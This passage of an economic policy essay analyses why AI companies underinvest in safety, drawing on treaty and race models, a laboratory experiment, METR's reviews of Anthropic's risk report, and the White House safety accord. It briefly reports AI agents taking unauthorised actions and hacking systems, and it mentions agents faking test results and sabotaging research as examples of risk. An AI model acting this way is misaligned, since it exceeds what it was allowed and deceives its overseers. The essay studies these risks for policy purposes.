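Companies sometimes put safety work ahead of commercial work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July hack had forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents in its own tests had come to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

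These steps followed embarrassing failures, so the companies were partly protecting themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

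Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had accepted "costly delays" to both sales and its own use of its models.

The release pause is the clearer sacrifice, because Anthropic gives up sales to protect people who mostly aren't its customers. Anthropic will recover some of the cost of the training delay, because better security protects its most valuable property and better alignment makes the next model easier to sell.

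*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recently listed shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened that day. If investors were rewarding caution, the delay had a private return. But they may have been buying because of rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's price movement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

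The six-week delay may not slow AI much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

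The group expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. The group estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. How much these delays would lower the risk depends on what people do with the extra time.

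In June, Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic's November steps are consistent with its June argument, because they are small enough to leave it near the front. OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

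### What outside reviewers found

A company can make its safety work visible by letting outsiders check its safety claims. METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

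The review was fairly light. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but no other private evidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage but did neither.

Anthropic's openness in commissioning a review led to public criticism. A rival that commissioned no review avoided such criticism, and customers comparing the two might well have concluded that the rival was safer. Voluntary reviews can therefore hurt the more open company commercially, unless customers treat a refusal to be reviewed as a bad sign or the law requires every company to take part.

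METR's later work shows how competition keeps safety evidence from the public. Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published version. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions.

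Anthropic's secrecy is reasonable if the hidden details would speed up its competitors. But it also leaves customers without the evidence they would need to reward a safer company.

### Who else pays

Governments can fund work that companies neglect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees, which falls in one of the three areas Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid. The British government's AI institute develops tests for dangerous capabilities and runs them on leading companies' models. Delaney and colleagues argue that public testing is useful even though companies do a lot of their own, because a company may prefer easy tests. An outside tester that depends on the company's fees is also tempted to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been with their clients.

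The free-riding problem remains when governments fund safety work. British taxpayers pay for the £59 million programme, but if it succeeds, people everywhere will be safer. Each government can therefore leave the spending to others, though a country may gain expertise and influence from doing the work itself.

Philanthropists also fund this work. The Sloan, Omidyar and McGovern foundations supported the study by Strauss and colleagues. Donors achieve most by funding useful work that companies won't do, but neglect alone is a poor reason to fund something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, long championed research that tries to formalize ideas such as "agency" mathematically. It has since moved away from this research because it became pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

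Outside researchers also have less influence than the companies. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. They recommend giving independent researchers structured access to data on how people use AI systems, and suggest legal protection for companies that share it, because companies fear the data could be used to sue them.

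Liability rules can make a company pay for harm to strangers. They work best when a court can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford the damages. Courts can't identify who caused a failure among many interacting systems, and companies can't afford the damages from a catastrophe. Liability for known dangers can also discourage a company from looking for them, as Delaney and colleagues feared would happen with experiments on misaligned models. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every company to test for these dangers, so that ignorance would no longer be a defence.

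Compulsory insurance could give a company a financial reason to prevent more of the harm it might cause. The measure in the earlier example costs $300 million a year and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the law required $400 billion of cover, and the premium matched the expected payout, the measure would cut the company's premium by $400 million a year. The disaster would still wipe out the company, so the measure would also still save its owners an expected $100 million a year. Their net gain would be $200 million a year, compared with a net loss of $200 million without the insurance.

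This works only if the insurer can tell that the company has become safer. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes, and Cotra's point about the lack of settled measurements applies to insurers as much as to customers. If an insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Coverage on this scale may also be impossible to buy, since Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole industry can pay. A government could act as insurer of last resort, but to set fair premiums it would need to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

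## How much free-riding is left

AI companies do some safety work because it is profitable and leave other work undone because it isn't. A small example with invented numbers shows how much free-riding this leaves. It separates the amount of safety work companies do from the shortfall, since the two are easy to confuse.

### Five developers

Five equal developers each choose how much safety work to do. Doing q units costs a developer q²/2 million dollars, so 2 units cost $2 million and 8 units cost $32 million. Costs rise this quickly because a developer starts with the easiest work. After q units, one more costs about q million dollars. Each unit lowers the risk of a disaster, and that reduction is worth $10 million to the five developers together, or $2 million to each.

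With no private return, a developer adds work until the next unit would cost more than the 2 it gets back, so it does 2 units. The best level for the five together is 10 units each, because the group gets back 10 from every unit. Each developer acting in its own interest therefore does 20 per cent of the best level, a shortfall of 8 units.

Now suppose customers start paying for safer products, and each unit brings its developer a private return of 6. The developer gains 8 from every unit, so it does 8 units. But the best level rises too, because a unit is now worth 16 to the five together, 10 from the lower risk and 6 from the better product. Each developer should do 16 units. Self-interest produces 50 per cent of that, and the shortfall is still 8:

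what each developer does = 2 + private return

what would be best = 10 + private return

shortfall = 10 − 2 = 8

The private return appears in both of the first two lines, so it cancels out and the shortfall stays the same. The shortfall comes from the 8 that each unit is worth to the other four developers. Selling a safer product gives nobody a reason to count that value. The money lost through free-riding also stays the same, at 32 per developer, but it falls from 64 to 25 per cent of what the developers could gain. Similarly, in climate models, cleaner air gives self-interested regions a reason to cut much more carbon, but the world still warms by 5.1°C.

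Someone who cared only about preventing disasters, not about better products, would keep the original target of 10 units. Measured against that target, the private return raises each developer from 2 units to 8, and a private return of 8 would close the gap. This is the best case for co-benefits, and it holds only if the work that customers pay for lowers the risk of disaster as much as other safety work does.

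### A limited number of researchers

Suppose a developer can do safety work that customers pay for, such as stopping an agent from faking test results, and safety work that nobody pays for, such as making sure a model would never sabotage research. A unit of either kind lowers risk by the same amount, and costs rise separately for each. The developer has enough skilled staff for 8 units in total.

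Before customers pay for anything, the developer does 2 units of each kind of work and has staff to spare. Once customers pay 6 a unit for one kind, the developer would like to do 8 units of it and 2 of unpaid work, but it doesn't have enough staff. It moves staff between the two until the last unit of each brings the same net gain. This happens at 7 units of paid work, where another unit would be worth 8 and cost about 7, and 1 unit of unpaid work, where another would be worth 2 and cost about 1. Unpaid work therefore falls by half when customers start paying for the other kind. If they paid 8 a unit, the developer would do no unpaid work.

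Hiring increases unpaid work only until the developer has staff for 10 units. At that point it is back to 2 units of unpaid work, and hiring more people would not raise that number. Lessons from paid work might also make unpaid work cheaper, as Christiano hopes. If they halved its cost, a developer with staff for 8 units would do about 1.3 units of unpaid work, still less than before customers started paying.

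If both kinds of work lower risk equally, 7 units of paid work and 1 of unpaid is also the best way to use a team of this size, and the only problem is that the team is too small. If paid work does less to prevent disasters, the division of work becomes a problem too. Suppose the lower risk from a unit of paid work is worth only 2 to the five developers, while that from a unit of unpaid work is still worth 10. The best use of the team would then be 3 units of paid work and 5 of unpaid, but the developer does 6.2 and 1.8.

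### When the shortfall shrinks or grows

The shortfall stays at exactly 8 because the example assumes that:

- every unit of safety is worth as much as the one before;
- the private return is new value, not money taken from rivals;
- only the five developers benefit from lower risk;
- the developers are equal, and their efforts simply add up.

Changing these assumptions changes the result, sometimes a lot.

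| Assumption | Shortfall with no private return | Shortfall with a private return of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 8 |
| Extra safety is worth less as it accumulates | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Extra safety is worth more as it accumulates | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| 57 per cent of the private return comes from rivals | 8 | 4.6 |
| People outside the companies value each unit at another 40 | 48 | 48 |

In the row where safety loses value, the first unit is worth 10 to the five developers together, and each unit added lowers the value of the next by 0.2. Without a private return, each developer does about 1.7 units where 5 would be best. With a private return of 6, each does about 6.7 where 8 would be best. The shortfall is smaller because work done for the private return has already removed most of the danger, so the developers lose less by neglecting the rest. With a private return of 10 the shortfall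 disappears, because by then an extra unit of safety has no shared value.

This is the most hopeful version of the co-benefits argument. It is plausible for ordinary failures, where the first fixes prevent the most harm, but less plausible for protection that works only when nearly complete. A thief needs just one way to reach a model's weights, so closing the last gap can be worth more than closing the first. In the row where each unit of safety raises the value of the next by 0.04, the private return makes the shortfall slightly larger.

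The 57 per cent in the row on rivals comes from the example based on Tsoy's model. The five developers gain nothing as a group when money moves from one to another, so the best level rises only to 12.6 units, and the 8 units that each developer does are closer to it. Competition for customers can therefore correct some free-riding, but only on the work that wins customers.

The last row probably matters most, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no share of an AI company. Counting that harm makes the shortfall far bigger than any plausible private return.

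The average can mislead when developers are unequal. Suppose four of them earn the private return and do 8 units each, while the fifth sells to customers who don't care about safety and does 2. Together they do 34 units instead of 40, but if the danger depends on the least careful developer, the fifth developer's 2 units determine how safe everyone is.

### Would co-benefits help countries agree?

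An agreement could close the shortfall if every developer, or every country, promised to do what is best for all. Finus and Rübbelke studied climate treaties and mostly found that private returns do not make such an agreement easier, even though each member gives up less by joining.

In their models, identical countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the cuts that are best for their group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

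In their simplest model, each country either cuts emissions or doesn't. A cut costs the country 1 and brings every country a benefit equal to the benefit-cost ratio. Suppose the ratio is 0.1 and there are twenty countries. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 1 to get 0.1. In a coalition of ten that all cut, each member gets 1, which just covers its cost, and they assume that a country with nothing to lose by joining will join. If one of the ten left, the other nine would get only 0.9 each and would stop cutting, so it would gain nothing by leaving. With eleven members, one could leave and still benefit from the cuts of the other ten, who would continue. Ten is therefore the only stable size.

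Now add a co-benefit with a weight of 3, meaning that each country that cuts gets three times the ratio, or 0.3, for itself. Seven members are now enough, because 0.7 from one another's cuts and 0.3 from cleaner air cover the cost of 1. The treaty shrinks from ten members to seven, since a treaty that can survive with fewer members gives each of them less reason to stay. The formula for the stable size, rounded down to a whole number, is:

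members = 1 / benefit-cost ratio − weight of the co-benefit

The world as a whole ends up worse off with the co-benefit. The twenty countries' combined gains, including cleaner air, fall from 10 to 9.1. In this model, co-benefits reduce cooperation most when their weight is just below 9. At a weight of 8, the treaty would have only two members. Above 9, cutting emissions is in each country's own interest, and all twenty do it without a treaty.

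Finus and Rübbelke concede that this is almost a "toy model", and the result comes from giving countries an all-or-nothing choice. In a more realistic version, countries choose how much to cut, and their costs rise as in the example of the five developers. Stable treaties then have three members, with or without co-benefits.

Putting the five developers' numbers into that version shows why. Without a private return, the three members do 6 units each and the two outsiders do 2. With a private return of 6, the members do 12 and the outsiders do 8. The treaty adds 12 units to the total in both cases. Without the private return, an outsider would get 36 by becoming the fourth member and 42 by staying out. With it, the outsider would get 114 by joining and 120 by staying out. Staying out gains the outsider 6 either way, because a co-benefit rewards outsiders for their own work too.

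By Finus and Rübbelke's formula, a treaty among three parties closes 45 per cent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation when there are five parties in total, and 3 per cent when there are twenty.

In the remaining version, each extra unit of climate protection is worth less than the last, and stable treaties have at most two members. Co-benefits occasionally make a two-country treaty possible where there would otherwise be none. They raise the highest benefit-cost ratio at which two countries will cooperate from 0.41 to 0.59 when there are three countries, but only from 0.07 to 0.08 when there are seven. So even where the declining value of extra protection makes the shortfall smaller, co-benefits hardly help countries agree to remove what is left.

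Co-benefits still help the climate. In the version with three members, total effort in the five-party example rises from 22 units to 52. Finus and Rübbelke argue that most of the extra effort would happen without a treaty, so it is little guide to whether countries will cooperate. Their models leave out scrubbers and treat all countries as identical, although the gains from cleaner air differ enormously between India and the United States. The journal version, *Public Good Provision and Ancillary Benefits* (Finus and Rübbelke, 2013), examines what would happen if countries took the extra benefits into account, which governments often fail to do.

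### A more hopeful game

Pittel and Rübbelke (2007), in *Climate Policy and Ancillary Benefits*, reach a more encouraging conclusion by viewing the danger differently. Economists often describe climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by staying out whatever the others do. Pittel and Rübbelke argue that this ignores the risk of catastrophe if nobody acts. They instead use the game of chicken, in which each country would like the other to do the work but would rather act alone than let the catastrophe happen.

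Suppose a country gets 0 if neither country acts, 2 if it acts alone, 5 if both act, and 8 if only the other acts. It does better by acting if it thinks the chance that the other will act is below 40 per cent. A co-benefit of 1, which it gets only if it acts, raises that threshold to 60 per cent, so the country will now act even when it thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to act. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a small co-benefit would usually not change whether the country acts.

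Pittel and Rübbelke conclude that co-benefits make countries more likely to join a climate agreement, especially developing countries, where they expect cleaner air to bring larger gains. The conclusion about developing countries is less certain because, in the strict equilibrium of the game, one country's co-benefit raises the probability that the *other* country acts. The conclusion therefore depends on reading the threshold as a measure of willingness. The game also has only two players, each of whom can avert the worst outcome alone.

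Both papers are about countries, so applying their findings to AI companies is an inference. Competition for customers makes staying out more tempting for companies than for countries. However, a government can force companies to comply, whereas nobody can force a country to cut its emissions.

It is also unclear which game the companies are playing. If a company believes its own restraint would avert a disaster even if its rivals carried on, the game is closer to chicken, and a modest private return could be enough to make it hold back. If it believes its restraint would only let someone else take the lead, as Anthropic argued about pausing alone, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Which game applies matters more than the size of the co-benefit, and neither paper can show which one applies to AI.

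### The race for speed

The five-developer example leaves out competition for the lead, which gives companies another reason to neglect safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

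Going faster adds danger because less safety research has been done by the time each new level of ability arrives. Gan measures the danger as hazard, a running total of the risk in each month:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−hazard)

A hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 per cent. Finishing a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, with 0.25 percentage points from getting the money sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the market. The company is one of three, so it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. It will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts hazard by at least 0.083, three times its gain from a month's lead. If one rule set the pace for all three, nobody would gain or lose a lead, and the companies would accept a month's delay that cut hazard by as little as 0.0025.

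| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race with a 25% safety share | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| Speed no longer helps a company win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

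The row with the 25 per cent safety share is the most relevant to co-benefits. If private returns led every company to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But the companies would also feel safer going faster, and would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. The same 25 per cent share combined with a common rule on speed lowers the probability to 4.1 per cent. The comparison makes commercial safety work look more effective than it is, because the model assumes that all safety research helps to prevent a catastrophe.

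The companies in Gan's model show the rebound effect that energy economists describe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. In the model's cases with more productive safety research, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

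One careful company achieves much less than a common rule. If it slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

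Publishing every advance immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. This is surprising because people usually worry that sharing destroys the incentive to invest. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, and Gan points out that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

All these figures are illustrations, not estimates of real risk. Gan takes two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of competition in the model to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be if companies race this fast, and how much slower they would go under a common rule, but not whether they do race this fast.

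The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe when companies race is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, no amount of competition makes the companies race as fast as Gan assumes. Delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, going slowly would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, so the companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

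The companies in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much a private return from safer products would slow them. It suggests that a company that earns more from reliable AI models has a reason to do more safety research, but just as much reason to finish first.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a simple race and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

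Participants who made a larger share of unsafe choices also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A higher maximum gave participants a stronger selfish reason to be safe, much as a larger private return would give a company.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would lead to safer choices, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. Their other prediction, that people who disliked risk would choose more safely, also failed. Participants often chose unsafe development even when it could bring a 90 per cent chance of a setback.

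The participants paid more attention to each other. In the researchers' fullest analysis, a participant's odds of making an unsafe choice nearly doubled if their opponent had made one in the previous round. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 per cent. People who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

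The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safely, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead did not seem to make them more careful. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

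Selfish reasons to be safe may still matter over a longer period. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread. With strong pressure to copy success, always being unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then respond to the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start safe and then respond. Private risk therefore affected which strategy did best, but it had to be very high before starting safe did best.

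A laboratory game is a rough guide to how a company's board would behave. This one also contains no public good, since an unsafe choice puts only the person who makes it at risk. It tests whether a selfish reason for safety survives the pressure of a race, not whether people free-ride. The participants' reactions to each other suggest that one company cutting corners could undo some of the effect that private returns have on its rivals.

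### The White House accord

The leading American AI companies have now made a joint promise about safety. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which news reports list under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four parts: internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

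The accord covers some work that customers rarely pay for. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI did not visibly lose customers over the hacking of Hugging Face, so the companies promised to work to prevent incidents that the market had not pushed them to prevent.

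The accord is voluntary, however, and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It lets each company develop AI as fast as it likes, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Its audits could lead companies to do more or better safety research, but the companies would cancel part of the gain by going faster. Making the accord's four parts compulsory would not change that, because none of them concerns speed.

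Six signatures are not strong evidence that the companies have overcome free-riding. Companies have little reason to stay out of an agreement that requires little of them, whereas memberships in treaty models such as Finus and Rübbelke's are small because members must do what is best for the whole group. A limit on speed would be a much harder test, and it might also need government approval because, as Gan notes, even meetings to set common safety standards may raise concerns under competition law.

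The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

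An audit could bring a financial return on some safety work that now has none if customers and insurers saw the results, but the accord does not require anyone to publish them.
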